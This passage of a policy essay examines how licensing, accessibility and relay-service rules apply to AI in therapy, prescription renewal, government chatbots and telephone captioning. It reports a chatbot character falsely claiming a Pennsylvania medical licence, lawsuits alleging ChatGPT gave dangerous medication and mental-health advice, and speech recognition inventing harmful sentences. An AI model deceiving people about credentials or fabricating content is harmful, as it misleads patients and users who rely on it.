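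Nevada's test is easier to apply because an investigator can look at the developer's instructions and marketing. It is also easier to avoid, since a developer can sell a companion and never mention mental health. Utah's test, based on what a reasonable person would believe, is harder to avoid by relabelling the product. Any of these tests can work against a product presented as therapy, but none can reliably identify which individual sentences count as therapy. A regulator that tried would have to read private conversations.

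The bans therefore most restrict products designed, and perhaps tested, for mental health, while a general chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy can keep answering the same person. Defenders of the bans can fairly reply that people put more trust in a product sold as therapy, and that the state has always policed that claim first. This is a good reason to ban the claim, which is roughly what California did, but a weaker reason to ban the service.

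### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone furthest in the other direction. A 2024 law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy run a regulatory sandbox, in which it can waive state rules for companies that use AI. In January 2026 Doctronic, a telehealth company, began using an AI agent there to renew prescriptions. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

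A patient must first acknowledge a notice that they are dealing with generative AI, and can ask for a human doctor at any time. The patient then proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label, and the system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. The agent asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if its guidelines allow, and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

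Doctronic's refill pilot in Utah covers 191 drugs, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Most are everyday medicines for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, depression, asthma and contraception. Doctronic left out injectable drugs for safety, but it included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, for which a missed drug interaction can be serious.

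Under the agreement, licensed doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare instead describes the second phase as a 10% sample. If two of those 1,000 patients received a dangerous renewal, a full review would cover both cases, while a 10% sample would miss both about 81% of the time.

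Utah's licensing division exercised enforcement discretion when it agreed not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against a doctor whose only part in a renewal is "being the named prescriber". A licensed person's name still appears on the paperwork, but in the later phases that person may have decided nothing. The regulator has thus arranged for the rule that a prescriber must be human to be obeyed in form only. The agreement leaves patients free to sue Doctronic, but TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

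The state published five months of results in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and the figure rose to 97% after a second doctor looked at the rest. Reviewers thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. At these rates, out of 1,000 requests, the agent would recommend about 720 renewals, about 22 of which neither reviewer would accept, and would refer about 87 patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

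These results are encouraging but weaker than they look. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has begun an independent review. A second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so their review would miss any symptom the agent never asked about. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's office considers the related question of whether Doctronic should need access to patients' existing health records.

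About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. An outside team had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. Because doctors were still approving every renewal, the lack of incidents mostly reflected how the agent and the doctors performed together.

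Doctronic's application had relied partly on a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which its system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Diagnosis is a different task from deciding whether somebody should stay on a blood thinner, so the state sensibly required a pilot. It deserves credit for asking for this evidence, which nobody did when Tessa changed.

The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme only after it had begun. In April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme, writing that a renewal involves clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role is advisory. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

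Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the pilot in effect gives "something that is not human a medical license", and wants AI to meet common standards like those for doctors (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services openly. Such a licence would at least have conditions that a board could enforce, whereas a waiver lasts only as long as the contract. Utah cannot waive federal law, but this matters little for now because the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

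### Chatbots that claimed to be doctors

Pennsylvania filed a lawsuit in May 2026 over a chatbot that falsely claimed to be licensed. Character.AI lets users create characters that other people can talk to. A state investigator searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." When the investigator reported feeling sad, empty and tired, Emilie mentioned depression, offered an assessment and said that considering medication was within a doctor's remit. When asked about Pennsylvania, Emilie claimed to be licensed there and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

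The state has asked the court to stop Character.AI from practising medicine unlawfully. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it is the first such case by state regulators against a chatbot developer. The statute does not require the state to prove that anybody was hurt. It is harder to decide who practised medicine, because a user wrote the character, as Dechert notes, while the model generated the licence number and the company ran the service. The state argues that the company practised medicine by allowing the character to present itself as a doctor. Character.AI tells users that its characters are fictional, so the court may also have to decide whether that general notice outweighs a character's specific false claim to be a doctor.

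A reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA got false Pennsylvania licence numbers from bots on five other sites (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*). In some of these tests the reporter had written the doctor's description, and a user who does that is hardly deceived about who is speaking. The deception is more serious with a ready-made character like Emilie.

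Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports that Texas has also investigated Character.AI over bots that pose as mental health professionals. Kentucky's lawsuit instead alleges that the company exposed minors to harm in breach of consumer law. The Pennsylvania court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026.

Private lawsuits go further and treat the advice itself as unlicensed practice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another suit, ChatGPT is accused of breaking California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health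 crisis*). These cases also appear to be undecided. A ban on false credentials would not help the epilepsy family much, because such a schedule is just as dangerous from a chatbot that admits it is not a doctor.

Companies may argue that a chatbot's words are protected speech. States gained some support in August 2026, when a federal appeals court upheld New Jersey's requirement that out-of-state doctors get a local licence before treating patients there by video. Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule* reports that the court placed the rule in a centuries-old tradition of regulating medical practice and did not apply the strictest free-speech test. But a doctor who consults with a patient is plainly practising medicine, whereas it is disputed whether a chatbot does so.

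### People with no clinician

Licensing has always protected patients by limiting who may help them, but this also reduces access to care, especially where clinicians are scarce. All but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* that many people with eating disorders never get evidence-based support. Illinois officials defended their ban as a way to protect both patients and the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2025). Protecting those jobs does not help people who cannot find or afford a provider.

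There is some evidence that a generative agent can help these people. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to either a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, much more than among those on the waiting list. The researchers had built Therabot for therapy, and staff monitored its messages and could step in, so the trial supports the use of a supervised product but provides little evidence about an unsupervised one.

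Scripted chatbots are a partial alternative. JEM, a rule-based chatbot studied by Sharp and colleagues, is already in use in two countries, but it cannot discuss subjects that its developers did not anticipate.

An Illinois resident who cannot find a therapist would probably be unable to use Therabot, because no licensed professional conducts its conversations, but can still use a general chatbot that nobody has tested as a treatment and no clinician monitors. A state that wanted to keep the protection while losing less access could permit generative therapy products on conditions like Utah's for prescriptions: a trial of the version on sale, human review of early conversations, and a new test when the vendor changes the model.

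## Web accessibility standards when each visitor gets a different page

The rules on investment and medical advice cover whether a reply is right for the person who gets it, but that person must first be able to use the reply, which is what accessibility rules cover. Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads a page aloud and depends on labels in the page's code. Some people who cannot use a mouse move through a page with a keyboard. If the developer has not planned for these users, they cannot use even a correct answer.

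Much of the law on web accessibility relies on one technical standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C).

### Success criteria, full pages and complete processes

WCAG consists mainly of success criteria, each worded to be either true or false of a given page. One requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Others require a text alternative for every meaningful image and a way to do everything by keyboard. WCAG also requires captions on videos, and people disagree about whether a human has to write them. Each criterion belongs to level A, AA or AAA. A page reaches level AA by meeting all the level A and AA criteria, which number 50 in version 2.1. A page with no images automatically meets the criteria about images.

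W3C's *WCAG Evaluation Methodology (WCAG-EM) 2.0* (2026), a guide for auditors, lists five conformance requirements, two of which cause most of the problems with generative agents. The first is that a page conforms only as a whole, so a city cannot leave a troublesome chart out of the assessment. The second is that if a page is one step in a process, such as paying a parking fine, every step has to conform.

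Auditors rarely have time to read an entire site. W3C advises them to choose pages that represent every kind of content and then add a random selection a tenth as large, such as eight pages for 80 chosen ones. If the random pages reveal a new kind of content or fault, the auditors choose more pages. Even if they find no errors, they cannot claim that the whole site conforms, because the pages they did not read may have errors.

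This method is useful because most pages stay the same between visits. Residents see the page the auditor saw, and correcting a fault removes it for everyone.

### The US rule for state and local governments

In April 2024 the Justice Department issued a rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act requiring the websites and mobile apps of state and local governments to meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA. The rule covers content that a government provides through a contractor, so it applies to a chatbot that a city buys from a supplier. Residents can sue, and a court can order the city to comply and to pay their lawyers. The city may argue that compliance would be an undue burden or would fundamentally alter the service, and the rule also excuses failures that have a minimal effect on access.

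Under one of the rule's exceptions, the city need not make a document conform in advance if it concerns a particular person's account or property and is password-protected. The exception applies only to conventional file types, such as PDFs and spreadsheets, so it covers a resident's tax bill in PDF form but not an AI agent's explanation of the same bill in a chat window.

### No page left to audit

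Suppose a city puts a generative agent on its website to answer questions about property tax. The agent replies in text, draws charts and builds short forms for appeals. Everyone opens the chat at the same address, but no two residents see the same content. Read literally, the full-page requirement means that the chat conforms only if it conforms in every conversation.

An auditor can talk to the agent, but nobody else will get the views those conversations produce. The views residents saw disappeared when they closed the window, unless the city saved them. W3C tells auditors to record the steps that lead to a view so that others can repeat them, but a generative agent can produce a different view from the same steps.

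Suppose 2% of the agent's views fail at least one criterion. About 20,000 of every million views would then fail. An audit of eight random views, as in W3C's example, would find no failure about 85% of the time, and an audit of 50 would find none about 36% of the time (0.98^50). An auditor would need to check 149 random views to have a 95% chance of finding even one failure, and finding it would not help the resident who received that view.

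This calculation assumes that failures occur at random, but many do not. If the agent always sets small text in a grey that is too pale, every view with small text fails, and the first audit will find the problem. Sampling is bad at finding faults that appear in some conversations but not others.

Under WCAG, a site can make a statement of partial conformance when it contains material its owner doesn't control, such as readers' comments. Under W3C's guide, one question is whether the owner monitors such material and repairs it within two business days. A city would have a weak case for putting its agent's replies in this category, since it chose the agent and wrote its instructions, and a repair two days later would come after the resident had left.

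### What a single audit can settle

The problem is smaller than it first appears, because a chat page has a fixed frame around the generated content.

| Part of the city's chat | Who decides how it works | What one audit can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Text box, buttons and keyboard access | The developer, before launch | Whether it works for every visitor |
| Announcement of new replies to screen readers | The developer, before launch | Whether it works for every visitor |
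| Text colours, if the agent cannot change them | The developer, before launch | Whether they pass for every visitor |
| Reply in plain text | The agent | Very little can fail, whatever the words |
| Chart, image, form or layout | The agent, in each conversation | Whether that one view passes |
| Text alternative for a generated chart | The agent, in each conversation | Whether that one description is right |

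A sighted resident sees a chat reply appear, but a blind resident may not know it has arrived unless the page's code makes the screen reader announce it. WCAG 2.1 has a criterion for such status messages, and a developer needs to meet it only once to cover every conversation.

Text alternatives are the hardest part. If the agent draws a chart of a resident's tax bills, which rose from $3,100 to $4,400 in one year, and labels it "Chart of property tax", software that only checks for a label will accept it, but a blind resident will learn nothing about the increase. A label that gave the wrong year would be worse than no label, because the resident might appeal against the wrong bill.

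The city could let the agent choose the numbers and have fixed code draw the chart and write the same numbers into a table. The developer can test that code before launch, and the table will match the chart. This would be better than having the agent reply only in plain text. Plain text would meet nearly every criterion by leaving out everything that could fail, but it would be worse for residents who understand a chart more easily than a paragraph, including some with cognitive disabilities.

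### Studies of generated pages

Most of the recent evidence concerns whole websites that AI agents build from a description. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents build 90 websites with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Each site was a course catalogue, a meal planner or a travel journal with charts. They ran three automated checkers on each site while a program worked through its features.

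None of the 90 sites passed. On average, 80 elements per site failed, and every site had text with too little contrast. Of the 30 versions of the travel journal, 25 had faulty charts or graphics. Yet 80 of the 90 sites did everything the researchers had asked for, so a city official who clicked through them would have noticed nothing wrong. In one catalogue, a button displayed the site's name but had the hidden name "Go to course catalog", so someone who controls a computer by voice could read out the visible words and get no response.

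The agents apparently knew about accessibility but did not act on it. Accessibility came up in the agents' reasoning in 39 of the 81 runs where the researchers could read it, but no agent checked its work for accessibility in any run. Results also varied between attempts. When the researchers repeated 12 set-ups three times each, the best and worst scores for the same set-up differed by an average of 6.6 points out of 100.

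Automated counts of faulty elements are only a rough guide to the problems people encounter. Three blind testers reported ten, seven and five problems on a meal planner where the checkers had found 15 faulty elements. On a travel journal with 25 faulty elements, the testers reported two or three problems each.

Huq and colleagues gave the agents written accessibility instructions (Skills) for 24 of the set-ups. One general Skill raised the average accessibility score from 88 to 92, and another for contrast cut the share of elements with contrast faults from 12.5% to 4%. Still, no site passed, and the general Skill lowered the average score for working features by 19 points. A city that judged its pages only by accessibility checks could publish a form that screen readers can read but nobody can submit.

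These agents had time to plan and test, unlike an agent that builds a form in the middle of a chat, but a form is much simpler than a website. If generated views fail as often as these sites did, the first view an auditor opens will show a fault, so sampling will hardly be a problem. It will become a serious problem once developers have fixed the common faults and only scattered ones remain.

Automated checkers mostly miss labels that are present but uninformative. *Measuring the Semantic Accessibility Gap in LLM-Generated Web UIs* (Calò, Gurita and De Russis, 2026) used language models as judges to look for them in 300 interfaces generated by models from 2024 and 2025. It counted 541 faults that had passed automated checks, such as an image described only as "image" or a link that reads only "Learn more". The exact number is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by type adds up to about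 twice that total, but vague buttons and links made up over half of the faults.

The researchers planted 721 faults to test the judges, which found between 80% and 92% of them. A city could use a judge like this to check each view before a resident sees it. If all 20,000 failures in the tax example were of this kind and the judge caught 84%, about 3,200 would get through. Planted faults are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so more could get through in practice.

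Four human experts also rated 324 elements from these interfaces and agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (a kappa of about 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). For instance, they disagreed about whether "company logo" is a good enough description. WCAG treats each criterion as true or false, but whether a label is descriptive enough depends partly on who is judging, even on a page that never changes.

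Pages made by people are often no more accessible than AI-generated ones. The GAAD Foundation's *Global Accessibility Awareness Day (GAAD) Foundation Launches AI Accessibility Checker with ServiceNow* (2025) announced AIMAC, a benchmark that asks models to build sample pages in 28 categories. Government pages built by 37 models averaged 9.4 violations, compared with 37.2 errors on real government sites. The two figures come from different checkers, and real pages usually contain more than a sample does, so the true gap is uncertain. The comparison still suggests that a city could make an old website more accessible by having AI rebuild it, provided somebody tests the result.

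*Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed more than 30 studies and found that many evaluations did not directly involve users with disabilities.

### The extension of April 2026

The 2024 rule originally required governments serving 50,000 people or more to comply by 24 April 2026. Four days before that deadline, the Justice Department published *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. It gives these governments until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts until 26 April 2028. The Department could not just announce that it would not enforce the 2024 rule, as the FDA did with some medical software, because residents can sue on their own.

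Two of the Department's reasons involve generative AI. The first concerns lawsuits. The Department listed several new risks, including that governments "have been generating substantial amounts of content" with generative AI that is "potentially inaccessible". It cited a survey in which 60% of responding counties used generative AI at least monthly, along with warnings that models copy faults from inaccessible material and that image generators supply no text alternatives. The second concerns repairs. In 2024 the Department had counted on better technology to help governments comply, but it now concluded that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale". A member of Congress had made the same point about science and mathematics materials, arguing that people still have to check the results.

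The Department did not address views that exist for only one visitor. Its examples were emails, mayoral letters, policy documents and school curricula, which staff produce with AI and then send or publish in a fixed form. A city can audit a policy document in the ordinary way, whether or not AI helped write it. The tax agent's charts are harder to audit because each exists for only one visitor, and another year does not solve that problem.

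The growing amount of inaccessible AI content is also an odd reason for delay, since a deadline would have given governments an incentive to stop adding to it. The Department's best reply is that rushed governments would treat compliance as box-checking, as school associations had warned, and would spend money on lawsuits instead of repairs. Disability organisations, including the National Federation of the Blind, had opposed any delay and pointed out that the rule had been 14 years in the making.

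The Department also objected to the standard itself, because the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1 links to explanatory pages that W3C can change without notice. It said that these pages alter the requirements. That overstates the problem, because W3C tells auditors they don't have to use its techniques to judge whether a page meets a criterion.

Comments on the extension closed on 22 June 2026. The Department is considering changes to the substance of the rule and has left open the possibility of another delay. Governments must still make their online services accessible under the Act's general terms, so a resident who cannot use the tax agent can already complain or sue.

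### A product that promised compliance

Some website owners have looked for a product to handle accessibility for them. AccessiBe sold accessWidget, a plug-in that used AI to adjust a website automatically. One advertisement promised compliance with WCAG and the Americans with Disabilities Act within 48 hours for $490 a year.

In January 2025 the FTC alleged that accessiBe's plug-in did not make all customers' sites compliant and that the company had presented paid articles and reviews as independent opinions. According to the complaint, the plug-in sometimes failed on basic parts of a page such as menus, headings, tables and images. AccessiBe settled for $1 million, and the FTC made the order final in April 2025. The order bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website WCAG-compliant or keep it compliant over time.

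The order concerns advertising, so it does not make any page accessible. But it puts the burden of proof on the seller, which suits generated pages well. A supplier could not prove from test conversations that its agent always produces conforming views, but it could honestly claim that fixed code draws every chart, or that 3,000 sampled views contained 12 failures. A buyer can check these more modest claims.

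### The next standards

W3C has known for some time that page-by-page audits have limits. In working group minutes, W3C (2025) noted that conformance can be very difficult to verify when a website is too large to test realistically, and planned clearer advice on sampling. In a talk the same year, W3C (2025) listed voice, AI and agent interfaces among the challenges for its next standard, WCAG 3.

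W3C (2026) published the latest draft of WCAG 3 on 10 September. The draft replaces the web page as the basic unit with the "page/view", which can include an interface that has no address of its own. This unit fits a generated form better, but it leaves open which of a million views an auditor should examine. An owner can limit a conformance claim to a defined scope, such as a set of views or a process, but must include everything testable within that scope. W3C has not yet explained how to handle requirements that are untestable within some of the narrower scopes. The draft's section on conformance does not mention AI-generated content.

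The draft also introduces assertions, which are public statements about how an organisation works, such as that it tested its transcripts with people who need them. The city could assert that it tests its tax agent with blind residents every month. Such an assertion would shift some attention from individual views to the process that produces them, much as Ayres and Balkin proposed for liability. But assertions only earn an organisation a higher reporting tier, and W3C has not decided whether conformance can ever require them.

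The W3C draft requires pages to convey meaningful content changes to assistive software, except when the changes are "continuous, without pause". A developer might argue that this exception covers the many chatbots that display a reply a few words at a time. W3C could avoid this problem by requiring an announcement when the reply is complete.

None of this will help the city soon. According to W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction*, WCAG 3 is still a few years from completion, and a separate W3C task force was still drafting a paper on generative AI in May 2026. At W3C's *RQTF meeting* (2026), a participant noted that the draft discussed machine learning and generative AI but not agents.

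Europe already has a newer standard, version 4.1.1 of EN 301 549, which covers digital products and services and moves from WCAG 2.1 to 2.2. Ireland's National Disability Authority (2026) says it was published on 2 September. Its most promising provision for generated content concerns authoring tools, the software people use to create content. The 2021 version already required these tools to help users produce accessible material. According to Hidde, a contributor to the standard, the new version makes this requirement more specific and moves it out of the clause on software.

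An AI system that builds web pages for a city's staff is arguably an authoring tool, so the duty would apply to the product as well as to each page. The tax agent is harder to classify because residents use it to get answers and may not think they are creating anything. The standard has no special legal force yet. The European Disability Forum's *New European Standard on digital accessibility is out* explains that the European Commission must first check it and cite it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, meeting the standard will demonstrate compliance with the EU's accessibility laws.

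### A page made for one person

Some people see the variety of generated pages as the solution to poor accessibility. Nielsen, in *Accessibility Has Failed*, argues that nobody will ever design and test a separate version of a website for each major group of disabled users, but that AI could generate one for each person. WCAG can conflict with such personalization. Some people with light sensitivity find strong contrast painful, and if one of them asked an agent for a page in soft greys, the page would fail WCAG's contrast criterion.

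The conflict is easy to avoid because WCAG accepts a page that offers a conforming alternative version. The city can start everyone on a conforming page and let each resident ask the agent to change it. In *“AI” won't solve accessibility*, yatil says it is dangerous to hope, more broadly, that AI will make knowledge of accessibility unnecessary, and notes that people without disabilities often force such solutions on disabled people. That criticism applies when the system guesses that a visitor is blind and serves a reduced page, but not when the resident asks for the change.

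Giving each resident a different page also makes faults harder to report. Complaints about a shared form describe the same fault, and an official can open the form and see it. If each resident gets a different form, the official may open the chat, find nothing wrong and close the complaint. A blind resident may not know that something is missing, since nobody else gets the same page. When a resident reports a problem, the city could save the page they were shown so that somebody can check it.

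## Interpreters, captions and relay operators whom the rules require to be human

Some people cannot use even an accessible page or a correct spoken answer until a go-between puts the words into another form. A deaf patient may need a doctor's speech in American Sign Language (ASL), a caller with hearing loss may need the other person's words in writing, and a patient who speaks little English may need the doctor's words in Spanish. Three sets of US rules provide for a go-between, and all were written with a human one in mind.

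Regulations under the Americans with Disabilities Act require public bodies and businesses to communicate effectively with disabled people, sometimes through a "qualified interpreter", who can interpret "effectively, accurately, and impartially, both receptively and expressively". "Receptively and expressively" means the interpreter can understand what a deaf person signs and also sign back. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Communicating Effectively with People with Disabilities* (2026), written notes are enough for a shopper's simple question, but a patient who signs will generally need an interpreter to discuss a serious diagnosis.

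The second set covers telephone relay services, which the FCC oversees and telephone companies pay for through a central fund. In the text form, a person types, and an operator reads the words aloud to the other party and types back the reply. In the video form, the operator is a sign language interpreter. The FCC's rule, which the National Association of the Deaf (2020) quotes, requires the same qualities of these interpreters as the disability regulations do. Operators must relay every word unless the user asks for a summary. They may not intentionally alter a conversation, disclose it, or, with narrow exceptions, keep a record of it after the call.

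The third rule, from 2024, concerns language, not disability. The eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* applies to health programmes that serve people with limited English. If a hospital uses machine translation, a "qualified human translator" must review the translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights or care, when accuracy is essential, or when the source text is complex or technical.

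### Impartial and confidential software

Software could satisfy much of this wording. A tester can measure its accuracy and effectiveness. The ban on intentionally altering a call is even easier to satisfy, because software has no intentions in the ordinary sense and could garble every sentence without breaking the ban. The duty to relay every word is more useful because it depends on what reaches the user. The health rule's requirement for a human reviewer is the only one software cannot meet.

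Impartiality is harder to carry over. For a person, it means taking neither side. The health rule restricts hospitals from relying on relatives to interpret, and a husband who interprets for his wife may well leave out what she says about him. Software has no such personal stake, so it would be better than the husband. But it may understand some accents and voices much worse than others, and the Clear2Connect Coalition (2019) listed algorithmic bias among its objections to fully automatic telephone captions. A generative agent, unlike a captioning program, can also answer a question that it should only pass on, such as when a patient asks the doctor whether a drug is safe in pregnancy and the agent has a plausible answer of its own.

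Automation also changes what confidentiality requires. A human operator who keeps no notes will soon forget most calls, but captioning software produces a transcript of the whole call, and the provider may have sent the audio to another company's servers. Protecting confidentiality therefore means deleting files, controlling suppliers and keeping calls out of training data. The FCC has treated automation as a gain for privacy because no stranger hears the call. Someone discussing a test result may agree, but they cannot check what the provider deleted, so an auditor has to do so.

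### Captions without an operator

The FCC has gone furthest in replacing human go-betweens with software, starting with captioned telephone service. A person with hearing loss talks and listens as usual while reading captions of what the other party says. Use of the internet version grew from about 29 million minutes in 2011 to 362 million in 2017, and the relay fund paid for every minute.

In June 2018 the FCC issued a declaratory ruling that captions made by speech recognition alone qualify for payment. The summary in the Federal Register (2018) shows that this was a small legal step. The statute defines relay services as those that let people communicate in a way "functionally equivalent" to a voice call, and the FCC's definition of the captioning service didn't specify how a provider must produce the captions. The FCC had already approved a form of the service in which an operator repeated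 the caller's words into speech recognition software trained on the operator's voice, then corrected the text the software produced.

The FCC expected automatic captions to appear sooner, cost much less and keep working when a storm closed a call centre, but it did not require them. Providers could use software alone, software with an operator, or stenographers, and customers could choose among providers.

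A provider that wanted to use software alone had to apply for certification, support its performance claims with evidence, and explain how it would keep calls confidential. If it planned to mix methods, it also had to explain when it would switch between them. The FCC could grant conditional certification, which lets a provider collect payment while the agency checks its actual performance. The FCC's *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2021) records one granted to ClearCaptions in April 2021. The Hearing Loss Association of America's *FCC Grants Conditional Certification to Clarity Products to Provide IP CTS* (2020) announced an earlier one, for a captioning app.

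Every provider had to meet the FCC's minimum standards, but those standards set no figure for accuracy or delay. The FCC Disability Advisory Committee's *Methods for Assessing the Quality of IP Captioned Telephone Service (IPCTS)* (2017) pointed to a growing need for minimum quality standards the year before the ruling. After the ruling, TDI (2018), which represents deaf and hard-of-hearing people on telecommunications, reported that consumer groups supported the telephone company Sprint's request to clarify or reconsider the approach. Clear2Connect wanted the FCC to hold off certifying providers until it had standards to test them against.

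Human captioners had never had to meet a numerical accuracy standard either. *FCC Proposes Automating Phone Captioning* (Kim, 2018) quoted Lise Hamlin of the Hearing Loss Association of America, who expected errors from both operators and software and pointed out that a call to a doctor or in an emergency could be a matter of life and death. TDI's *Consumer Groups and Accessibility Researchers Respond to FCC's Proposed Rulemaking* asked for the same measurable standards for both, with independent testing. This is better than banning software, because it would also expose bad human captioning.

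In MITRE's *Telephone Caption Quality Measures and Metrics* (2024), a working group of advocates, providers and researchers found that captioned calls, available in the US since 2004, still had no standard for accuracy or delay. The FCC proposed such standards in 2020 but has not adopted them. The working group agreed unanimously that captions may not yet be able, by any measure, to make a call equivalent to an ordinary one.

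### What word error rate misses

In *Captioned Telephone Services Quality Metrics* (2021), the FCC proposed measuring captions by word error rate. A tester counts the words that the captions replace, leave out or add, and divides the total by the number of words spoken. The table compares three sets of captions for a 1,000-word call between a patient and a clinic.

| What went wrong | Word errors | Word error rate | What the patient reads |
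|---|---|---|---|
| An operator fell behind and skipped 40 words such as "um" and "the" | 40 | 4% | Choppy but correct advice |
| Software added "The doctor says you can stop taking it on Friday" | 10 | 1% | False permission to stop a medicine |
| Software dropped the "not" from "You should not take it tonight" | 1 | 0.1% | The opposite of the advice |

The ranking is backwards. The FCC saw part of the problem and asked whether to count only "major" errors, which some providers defined as those that significantly change, obscure or reverse the meaning. It worried about the cost of sorting errors and about disputes over which ones were major. The MITRE group also discussed measures that account for severity, but recommended word error rate until someone shows that another measure is better. It wanted any replacement to match users' judgments more closely and to give the same score when a test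 is repeated. A panel of human judges may not score consistently enough to meet the second requirement.

An average can hide invented sentences even when it uses a good measure of severity. Suppose one call in 500 contains the false sentence about Friday and every call has 1,000 words. The invented sentences add 10 errors per 500,000 words, which raises the provider's word error rate by 0.002 percentage points. A provider that handles 100,000 calls a month would mislead 200 callers in that month. A tester would need to check about 1,500 calls for a 95% chance of catching at least one example.

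An invented sentence is also hard for the caller to notice. MITRE points out that people on the telephone can clear up misunderstandings as they go. A gap or a nonsensical word prompts them to ask the other party to repeat what they said, but a fluent invented sentence on the right subject doesn't.

Some speech recognition models produce such sentences because they work partly like a language model, choosing each word from the sound and the preceding words. When the sound provides little information, they can continue with something plausible. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) documented this in OpenAI's Whisper as it worked in 2023. Roughly 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence or implied a false authority.

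The recordings included people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text more often for them than for the comparison group, which the researchers linked to the longer silences in their speech. The same problem could affect speech-to-speech relay, in which an operator who is used to unclear speech repeats a person's words to the other party. The FCC's *Analog Telecommunications Relay Service Modernization* proposes to pay for an internet version. If a provider automated it with a model like the old Whisper, most of the invented text would affect the people the service is meant to help.

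The 1% rate is out of date and should not be applied to today's models, but the FCC's more recent tests do not provide a current rate. *Telecommunications Relay Services and Speech-to-Speech Services* (2026) reports that the FCC's testing laboratory has generally found that automatic captions match or beat the aggregate results of captioning providers on speed or accuracy. A provider's captions could do that well and still include an invented sentence in one call out of 500. The FCC could fix this by counting invented sentences separately and including long silences in its test calls. Its 2020 proposal called for static, background noise, accents and dialects, but did not mention silence.

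### Relay services in 2026

The FCC adopted the 2026 document, a notice of proposed rules, in January. By then automation had spread to text relay, where software speaks the user's typed words (in what counts as an artificial voice under the telephone consent rules) and writes down the reply. The FCC had certified two fully automatic providers, InnoCaption and Nagish, in late 2024, and only T-Mobile still offered text relay with human operators.

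The FCC asked whether it should ensure that text relay keeps human operators, perhaps by requiring every provider to offer one. The alternative is to rely on users to choose between automatic and human services. Accessibility organisations had already asked in May 2024 for a right to switch to human captions at any point in a captioned call. That right would help someone who finds during a call that the software cannot follow a nurse's accent, whereas changing providers would only help with later calls. Only one company still offers human text relay, so the choice could also disappear without any decision by the FCC.

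The payment rates may push providers the same way. For the year to June 2026, the fund paid $1.40 a minute for captions with an operator and $1.05 without. A provider that dropped its operators received 35 cents less a minute but saved most of its labour costs, which the FCC had found in 2018 made up the bulk of the total cost. The fund paid $2.197 a minute for text relay, whether or not a human operator took part. The FCC noticed that companies offering automatic captions and automatic text relay in one app could earn about twice as much by labelling a call as text relay. Rolka Loube's *FCC Releases 2026-27 TRS Fund Compensation and Contribution Formulas* (2026) reports that the FCC approved new rates on 30 June.

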